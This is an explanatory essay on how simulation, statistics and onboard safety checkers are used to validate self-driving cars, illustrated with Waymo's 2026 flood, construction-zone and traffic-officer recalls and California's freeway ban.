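Suppose engineers train a failure monitor on camera images rendered from a reconstructed scene. The images are blurred away from the recorded route, and planners often crash after leaving it. If the images are blurred in 80% of the moments before a crash but only 10% of safe moments, the monitor could catch 80% of failures just by detecting blur. Real camera images don't become blurred when the car changes course, so the monitor would miss most of these failures on the road. It might also raise a false alarm whenever a wet lens blurred the image.

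Training on replayed traffic could also make a monitor raise false alarms in ordinary traffic. Li and colleagues found that nearly two-thirds of the collisions in the tests with replayed traffic were not the planner's fault. A monitor trained on all of these collisions could learn that slowing down with a vehicle behind is dangerous, because replayed vehicles don't brake in response.

A simulator can also make dangerous behavior look safe. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes simulators that learned how a walking robot moves from 10,000 recorded moments, none of which included a fall. The simulators predicted other recordings accurately. But when the researchers used them to train controllers, the simulators predicted a fall in at most 0.2% of 512 runs. The same controllers fell in all 80 runs outside the learned simulators. During training, the controllers had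 learned ways of moving that the simulators wrongly predicted would be stable.

The researchers then built another simulator from the same data by combining five networks. This simulator made the opposite mistake with one of the controllers, predicting a fall in every run. A car's world model trained only on uneventful driving could make either mistake and mislead a checker that learned its safety values from that model.

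Training can favour a planner that does better in simulation but worse on the road, a problem researchers call model exploitation. Suppose a gentle planner would crash in 1% of real merges and a pushy one in 2%. If simulated drivers always make room, the pushy planner might crash in only 0.5% of simulated merges, and training would favour it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some reversal like this is essentially unavoidable when a world model is imperfect and the set of possible planners is large. It also derives a limit on how far ahead a planner can look while avoiding a less strict form of the problem.

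Training searches for behavior that earns a high score, so it can find simulator errors that a test on ordinary recordings would miss. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) therefore recommends testing a simulator by trying to exploit it, for example by looking for impossible contacts that earn a reward.

Developers can also reduce the influence of suspicious runs. *HaWMPO* (2026) describes a method for robots in which a separate model estimates how unreliable each imagined run is, and training uses that estimate. Engineers training a car's checker could leave out the moments that AETHER marks as untrusted, but they would lose some of the crashes the checker needs to learn from, because many crashes happen away from the recorded route.

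### Comparing simulation with the road

Realistic images don't guarantee that a planner will behave as it would on the road. Li and colleagues compared AETHER with OmniRe, the reconstruction method it builds on, using FID, which is like FVD but for single images. AETHER scored 16.9 and OmniRe 47.2, so AETHER's images were much closer to real ones. Yet UniAD's detection scores with the two methods were almost the same, 0.265 and 0.263.

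A more direct test gives the planner real and reconstructed images of the same moment and compares its plans. With AETHER, the plans differed by an average of 0.41 metres for UniAD and 0.38 metres for VAD. This comparison measures how well the images work on the recorded route, but not what happens once the car acts on its plan. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that three planners made similar errors on real and reconstructed scenes in open-loop simulation. In closed-loop simulation, UniAD's errors grew as it predicted further ahead.

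Researchers can compare simulated and recorded road users in the same way. Li and colleagues checked AETHER's simulated pedestrians against 1,083 recorded ones. The average position error was 0.267 metres, compared with 0.287 metres for pedestrians that followed a fixed script. The pedestrians' reactions to the car improved more. When the car gave way, AETHER's pedestrians stepped out earlier in 92% of cases, while the scripted ones never did. However, the recordings contained few examples of cars giving way, so the researchers set the strength of that reaction themselves.

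Another test is whether a simulator ranks planners correctly. NVIDIA ran four planners in 501 scenes with both OmniDreams and NuRec, and the ranking was the same in both. But three of the planners were versions of Alpamayo 1.5 with four, two or one camera, which should be easy to rank. The test also compared two simulators with each other, so it doesn't show that either would predict the ranking on real roads.

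Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, compared simulation with actual road driving. They measured how close the car came to another vehicle in 138 real drives through intersections, then repeated those drives in a reconstruction-based simulator. The correlation between the real and simulated distances was 0.995, where 1 would be a perfect match. They also simulated 781 other drives and combined all the results:

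estimate = F̄ − β (Ḡ − Ḡ′)

F̄ is the average on the road, Ḡ is the simulated average for the same drives, and Ḡ′ is the simulated average for the additional drives. β controls how much the simulation affects the estimate.

Suppose the road average is 10.6 metres, the simulated average for the same drives is 11.0, and the simulated average for the additional drives is 9.9. The road drives seem to have been easier than usual, since their simulated average is 1.1 metres higher. With β = 0.9, the estimate becomes 10.6 − 0.9 × 1.1, or 9.6 metres. In the real experiment, the estimate fell from 10.56 to 9.59 metres.

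The method reduced the variance of the estimate by 82.9%, which made its margin of error about 59% smaller. Without simulation, the researchers would have needed 807 real drives instead of 138 to reach the same precision. This is strong evidence that the simulator can help measure how the car drives on average under the conditions tested.

The benefit disappears when simulation and reality don't match. Another test measured how accurately a four-legged robot followed speed commands. The correlation between simulated and real errors was only 0.07, and using the simulation directly reduced the variance by 0.3%.

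### Why agreement on ordinary driving says little about emergencies

A simulator can match the road almost perfectly on average and still get a crash wrong, and the crash matters more to a safety checker than all the other drives. In the intersection test, the closest distance had a standard deviation of about 12 metres. Suppose a simulator reproduced 137 of the 138 drives exactly, but in the other the real car hit somebody and the simulated car missed by 2 metres. The correlation between the real and simulated distances would still be above 0.999.

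Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates average performance and may not fully capture safety-critical problems. In another experiment, they compared open-loop with closed-loop simulation. The correlation between the two was about 0.43 for how often the car came within one second of a collision at intersections, and 0.79 for its average distance from the recorded path near long vehicles. A good match on one measure therefore doesn't guarantee a good match on another, but because the two figures come from different kinds of scene, they don't prove that rarer events are harder to predict.

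Sensor errors can have the same pattern. AETHER's simulated lidar had a typical distance error of about 8 centimetres, based on the median squared error. But the root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes more weight, was 2.85 metres, because most readings were very accurate and a few were far off. If those few fall on the edge of a pedestrian or a thin pole, the typical error is a poor guide to whether the car would detect it.

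Researchers need records of real emergencies to check simulated ones. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares generated crashes with recorded ones. In the recorded crashes, drivers braked harder as the collision approached, and the paper's method, CrashSim, reproduced this pattern. But in scenarios from two earlier methods, LD-scene and Strive, the other vehicle mostly kept accelerating towards the self-driving car. A checker trained on those scenarios could learn to treat acceleration as the main sign of danger and miss a driver who is braking too late.

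## Why simulation cannot show that the unforeseen is covered

Engineers can correct a simulated driver who accelerates when real drivers brake, because they can compare the simulated driver's behavior with recordings of real crashes. They have no recording of a situation that nobody has met or imagined. A merely rare situation is different, because engineers can still imagine and simulate it. Waymo, for example, has simulated an encounter with an elephant, which its cars may never meet.

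Unforeseen situations can also look ordinary. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman compares two people beside stop signs. One is waiting to cross, with a hand on the pole of a fixed sign. The other is a road worker holding a sign on a loose pole. The car can drive on once the first person has crossed, but it must wait for the worker to turn the sign to "slow". A planner's training data could include thousands of people, poles and stop signs but no example that combines them in this way.

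### Known and unknown scenarios

The standard ISO 21448, which ISO (2022) publishes, covers dangers that arise when nothing in the car has broken, for example because a network misreads a scene. It divides scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they make the car behave dangerously:

| | Car behaves safely | Car behaves dangerously |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Ordinary driving that the developers have tested | Failures that a search or test has found |
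| **Unknown** | New situations that the car would handle anyway | Failures that nobody has found yet |

Waymo's school-bus fault was an unknown danger until the company noticed its cars driving past stopped buses.

Developers can test known dangers directly. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes this as finding the boundary where the system goes from failing to safe. Unknown dangers need a statistical argument. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains that developers must show with enough confidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard recommends methods including exploring real roads and testing a fleet over a long period, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025).

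Another method in the standard is to vary scenario parameters, either systematically or at random. Simulation is well suited to this and can reveal combinations that nobody expected, such as a cut-in that is dangerous only at one speed on one kind of bend. But it can't reveal a danger that depends on something missing from the simulator.

The number of scenarios tested is also a poor measure of safety. Reichenbächer and colleagues point out that risk depends on how likely each scenario is and how much harm it could do. A developer could simulate a million new scenarios and hardly reduce the risk.

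### What driving without a failure proves

NVIDIA's figure of 60,000 failure-free hours is one case of a general rule. After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes the chance of such a run, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 5%. For large n, it is approximately

p = 3 / n

NHTSA estimated 1.10 traffic deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in the United States in 2025 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*). Fatal crashes are slightly less frequent than deaths because some crashes kill several people. At roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without one to show that it is no worse than human drivers.

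Kalra and Paddock made a similar calculation in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, and arrived at 275 million miles, which they estimated would take 100 test cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. At Waymo's current pace of more than 4 million miles a week, a fleet could drive 300 million miles in less than a year and a half. But measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or roughly 40 years at that pace. Injuries are much easier to measure. At the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the 3/n bound requires only about 4 million miles without an injury.

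The bound holds only if the trials are independent and the failure rate stays the same, so the software and the roads must be the ones the claim covers. An update like the one that led Waymo's cars to pass school buses can change the failure rate, and miles driven in dry cities are weak evidence of safety in snow. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, argues that the calculation is still useful because it shows how weak some claims are even if nothing changes. The contributor also objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything known about a car except its mileage, when developers' many precautions justify some confidence before the first drive.

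Simulated miles do not count like road miles. If they did, the tens of billions that Waymo says it has would be strong evidence of safety: 30 billion miles without a fatal crash would put the upper bound on the fatal crash rate at one per 10 billion miles, a hundred times lower than the human rate.

The fatal crash rate is the sum of two rates, one for causes that the simulator can reproduce and one for causes that it cannot. Suppose a planner has driven 30 billion simulated miles and 300 million real ones without a fatal crash. If the simulator is perfectly accurate, the simulated miles limit the first rate to one in 10 billion miles. But they don't test the second, so the road miles alone limit that rate to one in 100 million, however many simulated miles are added.

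Even the first limit is too optimistic in practice, partly because of the sim-to-real gap. A thousand slight variations of one recorded scene also provide less evidence than a thousand independent trials. And if developers have trained the planner on the scenarios it failed, passing them afterwards is only weak evidence that it will handle new ones.

### How many kinds of surprise are left

Developers can use the surprises they have already met to estimate how often they will meet new kinds. Under the Good–Turing estimate, the probability that the next surprise is of a new type is

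P(new type) ≈ N₁ / N

where N is the number of surprises so far and N₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. If a fleet has recorded 1,000 surprises and 150 types appear only once, the estimate is 15%.

Of the 1,000 surprises in the record, 150 are of a type that appears only once, so each of them would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 999. At that rate, if surprises came once every million miles, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would meet a new type about every 12 days.

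The estimate assumes that surprises occur independently, that their probabilities don't change, and that engineers notice them and sort them into types consistently. If engineers put every fallen mattress, ladder and sofa into a single type called "object in the road", fewer types will appear only once and the estimate will fall, even though the road is no safer. The estimate also doesn't measure how dangerous the next new type will be.

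The number of types can decide whether testing works at all. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman compared two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its developers test for a billion miles and fix every problem they find. This table adds the Good–Turing estimate to his figures:

| | 100 types of surprise | 100,000 types of surprise |
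|---|---|---|
| How often each type occurs | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during testing | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Types seen during testing | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Chance that the next surprise is a new type | Almost 0% | 99% |
| Distance between surprises after all the fixes | Hardly any surprises left | 1.01 million miles |

The second world has a heavy tail, meaning a huge number of events that are each very unlikely but together happen often. A thousand fixes there make the car only about 1% safer. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds that under a heavy tail, finding enough of the unknown dangers might cost too much, even if all the evidence about the known ones looks good.

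Koopman didn't claim to know which world is the real one, and he put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he expects developers won't solve the problem in the foreseeable future, partly because the world keeps changing. He also warns that retraining does not always fix a fault, whereas the table assumes every fix works.

Simulation can't show that a safety checker covers unforeseen hazards, because the number of kinds of hazard in a simulator depends on what people built into it or what its training data contained. If a simulator contains 100 kinds, enough runs will eventually reveal them all. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next hazard is a new kind will then approach zero, even if real roads have 100,000 kinds.

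### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, describe a related training problem. Dangerous events are so rare, and driving involves so many variables, that most data contain almost no information about danger. The problem gets worse as a planner improves, because its failures become rarer.

A training program adjusts a network by averaging the changes computed from many examples. Ordinary driving adds random variation to this average but little information about how to avoid a crash. Suppose one example in a million is safety-critical. Liu and Feng prove that the variance of the average is then at least a million times larger than it would be if the program ignored the contributions from ordinary examples. The proof assumes that those contributions cancel out and that critical examples don't typically produce larger changes than ordinary ones.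 Liu and Feng expect the second assumption to roughly hold at the start of training.

Developers need to keep near misses as well as crashes in the training data. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, notes that the network needs them to learn which actions prevented a crash.

Liu and Feng consider the rarity of dangerous events the main difficulty and the shape of the tail inessential. This seems right for training but not for fixing unknown faults. Koopman's two worlds have the same rate of surprises, so learning from raw driving data is equally slow at first in both, but fixing the faults works in only one. Simulation helps with rarity because methods such as importance sampling can make a known danger common, but it doesn't help with a danger that the simulator can't produce.

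A planner that generalised well might not need its developers to foresee every danger. Liu and Feng point out that people typically learn to drive in under a hundred hours, and they see promise in models that combine vision and language. Benchmarks such as Fail2Drive test planners on hazards that were not in their training, which gives some evidence of generalisation. But people chose those hazards, so the results may not carry over to hazards nobody thought of.

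### Checking the consequence instead of the cause

The best counterargument is that a checker doesn't need to identify why a situation is dangerous if it can measure the consequence. A mattress, an elephant or a piece of aircraft in the lane would each shorten the gap ahead, so a checker that measures the gap can brake for any of them without recognising the object.

This greatly reduces what developers have to foresee, because a car can do harm in far fewer ways than there are causes of that harm. In his 2018 talk, Koopman recommended a similar division, in which safety depends entirely on a simple checker that enforces a set of safe conditions. He applied it to planning and control, but his slide had only question marks for perception based on machine learning.

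The approach fails when the danger does not appear in what the checker measures. Here is how a checker that measures only gaps and speeds would do:

| Danger | Would the checker notice in time? |
|---|---|
| An unfamiliar object in the lane | Yes, if the sensors detect it early enough |
| A sudden swerve by the planner towards another car | Yes |
| A burning vehicle beside an open lane | No, because the lane is clear |
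| A stopped school bus with no child in the road yet | Perhaps not until a child steps out |
| Spilled oil on a dry road | Perhaps not until the car fails to slow down |

The burning vehicle is Waymo's example. The company uses a vision-language model to recognise such scenes and suggest turning round or taking another route.

In the oil case, the checker measures the gap correctly but misjudges whether the car can stop within it. In the earlier lorry example, the slower car appears to have 11 metres to spare. If oil reduces its braking from 6 to 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 56 metres to stop but has only 30. It would hit the lorry at about 23 miles an hour even if it braked at once.

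Developers can add measurements, such as heat or grip, but somebody has to think of each one. A learned checker has the same limit when its training labels cover only collisions and broken rules. Koopman therefore argued in a 2018 blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, that cars also need to detect when they are in an unfamiliar situation. The car could then slow down or ask a remote assistant for help. In a more recent article, he calls this detection a huge technical challenge, because learned models tend to be overconfident in those situations. The assistant also needs enough information and time to respond, and may still give the wrong answer.

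### When the planner and the checker fail together

If the checker's misses have nothing to do with the planner's errors, the rate at which dangerous trajectories get through is the planner's error rate multiplied by the checker's miss rate. For example, if the planner makes a dangerous error in one situation out of 10,000 and the checker misses one dangerous error in 100, a dangerous trajectory gets through once in a million situations.

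Now suppose that a fifth of the planner's errors have a cause that also blinds the checker, such as a motorcycle that neither of them detects. The checker misses all of these and one in 100 of the rest:

(1/10,000) × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 20.8 in a million

The result is about 20 times worse. Improving the checker's performance on the other errors hardly helps:

| Share of planner errors that also blind the checker | Dangerous trajectories accepted per million situations, if the checker misses 1 in 100 of the rest | The same, if it misses 1 in 1,000 of the rest |
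|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| 20% | 20.8 | 20.1 |

ISO uses the term "multiple-point functional insufficiency" for weaknesses that cause danger only in combination, and its definition allows one condition to trigger several of them. Low sun, for example, might hide a pedestrian from both the planner and the checker. Developers can't safely multiply the two error rates until they know how often such shared failures happen.

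Simulation can hide these shared failures. If the simulator gives the checker the exact position of every road user, the checker will catch errors that it would miss on the road. A simulator that generates sensor data can reveal some shared failures, but only those involving objects and conditions it can produce.

Waymo's system may have this weakness. The company calls its validation layer independent, but the multiplication works only if the layer's misses are unrelated to the planner's errors, and the layer and planner may share information about the scene. According to Waymo's December 2025 article, the foundation model's structured descriptions of objects and roads make "powerful correctness and safety validation" possible in the car.

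Cameras, lidar and radar make it less likely that a motorcycle will be missing from those descriptions. Sharing information can also improve a checker, because one with its own simpler perception might not recognise a burning vehicle. Waymo has not published what fraction of the planner's errors the layer also misses, so outsiders can't tell whether the arrangement is closer to the first row of the table or the last.

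The same concern applies to Waymo's testing, because the Simulator and the Critic share the Driver's foundation model. If that model represents some kind of object badly, the Driver may mishandle it, the Simulator may rarely generate it, and the Critic may fail to flag the mistake. Waymo's newer world model, built on Genie 3, might not have the same gaps.

### What Waymo says simulation cannot replace

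Waymo does not present simulation as a substitute for driving on real roads. In December 2025, it wrote that "no amount of simulation" could reproduce the range of situations and reactions its cars meet when driving on their own. It said the same of manual driving and of trips with a test driver on board. In August 2026, Waymo added that driverless operation reveals new situations that people or simulations "might unconsciously smooth over". For example, if a test driver takes over early, the company can't find out how the car would have coped, and if a simulated driver always makes room, a bad merge can go unnoticed.

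These statements serve Waymo's interests because it has so many driverless miles, but they agree with the statistics, since only road miles test causes of failure that are missing from the simulator. Waymo also says that it can't find every rare case on the road, so it uses closed-loop simulation to find some of them before its cars encounter them.

ISO 21448 requires developers to plan for the dangers that both methods miss. Reichenbächer and colleagues explain that developers must set up a process before release for monitoring the cars in service, and that they may have to reassess the risk when a new danger appears.

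## Failures that driverless fleets met on the road

When a developer decides that its cars have a safety defect, it files a recall report with NHTSA that describes the defect, the events that led to the decision and the remedy. Waymo's reports from 2026 are a partial record of dangers that the company had not found or not fixed through simulation. They cover floodwater, closed freeway lanes and police officers directing traffic by hand.

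### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down but kept going. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio, Texas, during extreme weather.

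This hazard was foreseeable. Waymo had published a simulation of a flooded street in February, and the car in San Antonio detected the water. But presenting a planner with a realistic flood is only part of the work, because developers also have to decide what the car should do about it.

A car should stop for deep water, but stopping suddenly for a shallow puddle is dangerous when traffic is following at 40 miles an hour. The car can't tell the depth from the surface, so it has to act on a probability. If driving into deep water does 50 times as much harm as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the chance of deep water is above about 2%. If it does only ten times as much harm, the threshold rises to about 9%.

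To set that threshold, developers need to know how often water that looks a certain way is deep, and at what depth and speed the car loses its grip. They also have to decide how serious each kind of mistake is. A planner trained on simulated floods with no penalty for entering the water could learn to drive through them, however realistic the water looked. The recall report doesn't explain why the car in San Antonio continued, so the fault may have been in the planner's training, in a threshold or somewhere else.

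On the day of the event, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May, and NHTSA told it to describe that remedy in an amended report.

### Closed freeway lanes in Phoenix and the Bay Area

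The freeway failures began earlier the same month. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event in Phoenix on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. A Waymo safety committee began reviewing these events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had made operational changes, including better awareness of closures.

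On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and entered freeway lanes where construction was under way. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, said it "started freaking out" as the lanes merged (Washington Times, 2026). The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. According to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*, none of the 13 entries in the two areas caused a collision or an injury.

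Waymo said this may have happened because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

These causes need different tests. A simulator can reveal a recognition failure only if it produces realistic images of cones, signs and barriers. If it gives the planner the exact position of every cone, the planner will pass. Simple graphics can be enough to reveal wrong priorities, but the scene must contain both a closed lane and another hazard. Waymo's school-bus fault came from a similar conflict. With 30 kinds of hazard, there are 435 possible pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so developers can't examine every combination closely.

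Waymo decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. It began installing new software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June. The update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones and gave those zones higher priority relative to other hazards. It also improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles when they may be in a construction zone.

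The updated cars also slow down when they detect that they may be in a zone. This fallback is useful because it gives the car more time to avoid a worker. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop from 30 metres per second, but less than 19 metres from half that speed. In the San Antonio flood, the car also slowed down, but it still drove into the water at a lower speed.

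The right priority is also hard to set in advance. If traffic ahead stops suddenly, a closed lane might be the safest place for the car to go if it is empty, but the worst if people are working in it. A planner needs to distinguish these cases, and a simulator that rarely puts workers behind the cones does little to train it to do so.

### The same failure in the autumn

The June software did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). These three are presumably among the eight.

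According to Waymo's recall report, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), the company updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three more cars entered freeway lanes that cones marked as closed for construction.

| When | Cars entering closed lanes or construction zones | What followed |
|---|---|---|
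| 11 April | 1 | The company's review began on 20 April |
| 19 April | 5 | Freeway restrictions, then operational changes |
| 18 May | 7 | Freeway restrictions, then new software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Another software update on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | California's freeway ban on 11 November |

If the three cars near Burlingame are among the eight, then 18 of these 24 entries happened on just four days. Cars that run the same software can all misread the same row of cones, whereas a human driver usually makes that mistake alone. One confusing closure can therefore cause every car that arrives to fail until somebody intervenes. The 24 entries represent far fewer than 24 independent failures, and three entries in one day don't prove that the November update made things worse.

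By a rough estimate, the failure occurred once every 2 million miles that autumn. At Waymo's pace of more than 4 million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 23 million miles in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, when the eleven entries occurred. The rate per freeway mile was higher, because much of this driving was on city streets.

Waymo says it has driven tens of billions of miles in simulation. If confusing closures were as common there as on real roads, and the planner handled them equally badly, 30 billion simulated miles would contain about 14,000 such entries. Older software drove many of those miles, so the real number could be very different. Even so, a shortage of simulated driving seems an unlikely explanation. More likely, the simulated closures were too rare or too tidy, the scoring accepted a pass between cones, or engineers found the fault but their fixes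 didn't carry over to the road. Waymo has not published enough to tell these possibilities apart.

Closed lanes were a known danger after the events in May, if not before. Engineers could have rebuilt the scenes in simulation from the cars' recordings and varied them thousands of times. The failure that recurred in October is therefore stronger evidence about the limits of fixing known dangers than about unforeseen ones.

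### California's freeway ban

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on the state's freeways. The department cited the vehicles' repeated entries into construction zones where workers and equipment were present, and called the operations an "imminent hazard to public safety", the Associated Press reported. The entries had continued despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

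The department also cited an incident on Interstate 280 in San Francisco on 6 November, when a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles running a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic, so that crews can remove debris or deal with an accident on the clear road ahead. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past, according to Rivers, and video shows an officer swerving in front of it to make it slow down.

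Hogan was confused by his first traffic break but stayed behind the patrol car, because he could tell that an officer weaving across the road with lights on did not want anyone to overtake. A planner might treat the patrol car as just a slow vehicle that keeps leaving room to pass. An engineer could write a rule against passing a patrol car in this situation, but would first have to know that traffic breaks exist and describe them precisely enough for the car to detect one.

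By 17 November, Waymo had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the pause affected Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as the Bay Area and Los Angeles County. Waymo continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. To have the ban lifted, the company must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department has given no timetable.

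### An officer hidden from view

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns the closed freeway lanes, and Waymo still had no final fix for it at the end of the month. The other concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the event that led to the second recall involved a Waymo car that followed an officer's directions, then had its view of the officer temporarily blocked and was involved in a collision. Waymo had finished installing an update for this fault on 6 November.

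If an officer tells a human driver to wait, the driver will keep waiting even when a lorry passes between them. A planner that relies too heavily on current sensor data might go back to following the traffic light once the lorry blocks its view of the officer. This would explain the failure, but Waymo's public description is too brief to confirm it.

The scenario is easy to simulate once somebody has thought of it. Engineers need an officer, a signal to stop, and a vehicle that hides the officer for a few seconds. They can then vary when and for how long the officer is hidden, and check that the car waits every time. A test that kept the officer visible throughout could not reveal the fault, however many times it ran.

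### What the validation layer may have done

NHTSA does not mention Waymo's safety checker (the onboard validation layer) in its reports on the flood and the spring construction-zone entries, so any account of the checker's role in these failures is an inference.

The cars drove into the closed lanes, so either the safety layer accepted those trajectories, or it rejected them and the fallback took the cars in anyway. Acceptance seems more likely, because a path between two cones hits nothing and the car can easily follow it. Only a rule about closed lanes would reject such a path, and that rule works only if the car has recognised the closure.

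How much a better checker would have helped depends on which of Waymo's two stated causes applied. If the planner recognised the closure but gave more weight to another hazard, a separate rule against entering coned-off lanes could have kept the car out. If the car's perception missed the closure and the checker relied on the same perception, the rule would not have triggered.

A strict rule against driving between cones would also raise false alarms, because road crews often use cones to guide traffic into a lane that is normally closed or onto the other side of the road. A checker that enforced such a rule could leave a car stopped on a freeway.

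The flood is harder to interpret because either the planner or a checker may have slowed the car. If the checker intervened, its fallback was too weak. Otherwise, it may have lacked a rule about water or had a threshold that the water did not reach.

### What contained these failures

Waymo limited the harm partly by monitoring its fleet and restricting where the cars could drive. A quick response matters because every car in the fleet has the same fault. Suppose ten Waymo cars an hour reach a confusing road closure and half of them drive into it. The company can expect one car to enter if it notices the problem and redirects the fleet within 12 minutes, and ten if it takes two hours.

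Narrowing the operating domain, by limiting where or when the cars drive, can help before engineers understand a fault. Waymo restricted driving near flood-prone roads on the day of the San Antonio event, when it had no software fix to install. But these limits work only if the company can predict where the hazard will be. It can use weather forecasts for floods and published schedules for planned roadworks. A lane closure after a crash may not appear on any schedule, and nobody can map in advance every junction where an officer might start directing traffic.

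Waymo broadened its limits as the more precise ones failed. After the April entries, it made operational changes aimed at closures, but its cars entered another construction zone in May. By mid-November, its driverless cars no longer drove on freeways. A complete ban prevents all such entries on freeways, including those whose causes engineers have not found, but it also ends the freeway service.

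The June remedy added more remote assistance for cars that enter a construction zone. An assistant can help a car get out but will often be too late to keep it from entering, because a car at 30 metres per second covers 300 metres in ten seconds. Assistants can also make the wrong decision, as one did with the school bus in Austin.

Waymo can update its cars quickly because it owns them all. In June, it updated the fleet in two weeks. But a quickly installed fix may not work, and the entries on 9 November came three days after an update meant to reduce them. Engineers also have little time to test a hurried fix in simulation, and the change can cause new problems. The August 2025 release, for example, led cars to pass school buses.

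Outside pressure also played a part. Waymo's own committee restricted freeway driving the day after the May entries, but in November, California's order took effect six days before Waymo announced its wider restrictions. The state had adopted new rules in April, which California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes as strengthening its oversight and enforcement.

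All these methods work best on failures that become visible before anyone is hurt. Waymo had several chances to learn from cars that entered closed lanes without hitting anybody, but the hand-signal fault was discovered through a collision. When the first sign of a failure is a serious crash, monitoring can protect only people who encounter the failure later.

### Waymo's overall crash record

Despite these recalls, Waymo has a strong crash record. According to company figures cited by Potter, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes over their driverless miles than human drivers.

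Waymo produced the analysis itself. It divided the number of crashes by the distance driven and compared the result with a benchmark rate for human drivers. A reduction of 82% means that Waymo's cars had 18 injury crashes for every 100 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The result depends on choosing a fair benchmark, because city streets and freeways have different crash rates, and police reports miss some minor injuries. But even if the true human rate were a third lower than Waymo's estimate, its cars would still have 73% fewer injury crashes.

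The record and the recalls measure different things. The 24 entries into closed lanes and construction zones put workers at risk but caused no collisions, so the crash count does not include them. Waymo expanded its driverless service onto freeways only in 2025, according to the Associated Press, so the average probably reflects mostly driving on other roads.

Twenty-four entries without a collision are also too few to show that such entries are safe. If the entries were independent, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a collision would be about 12% per entry. If all the entries on one day count as a single trial, there were at most ten trials, and the bound rises to about 26%. The true risk may be far lower than either bound.

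Zoox recalled cars for braking unnecessarily, whereas Waymo's cars continued when they should have stopped or stayed out. The number of recalls is a poor way to rank the two companies, because Waymo's November recalls covered 17 times as many vehicles as the Zoox recall. A larger fleet usually drives more miles and meets rare situations sooner, even if each car is equally safe.
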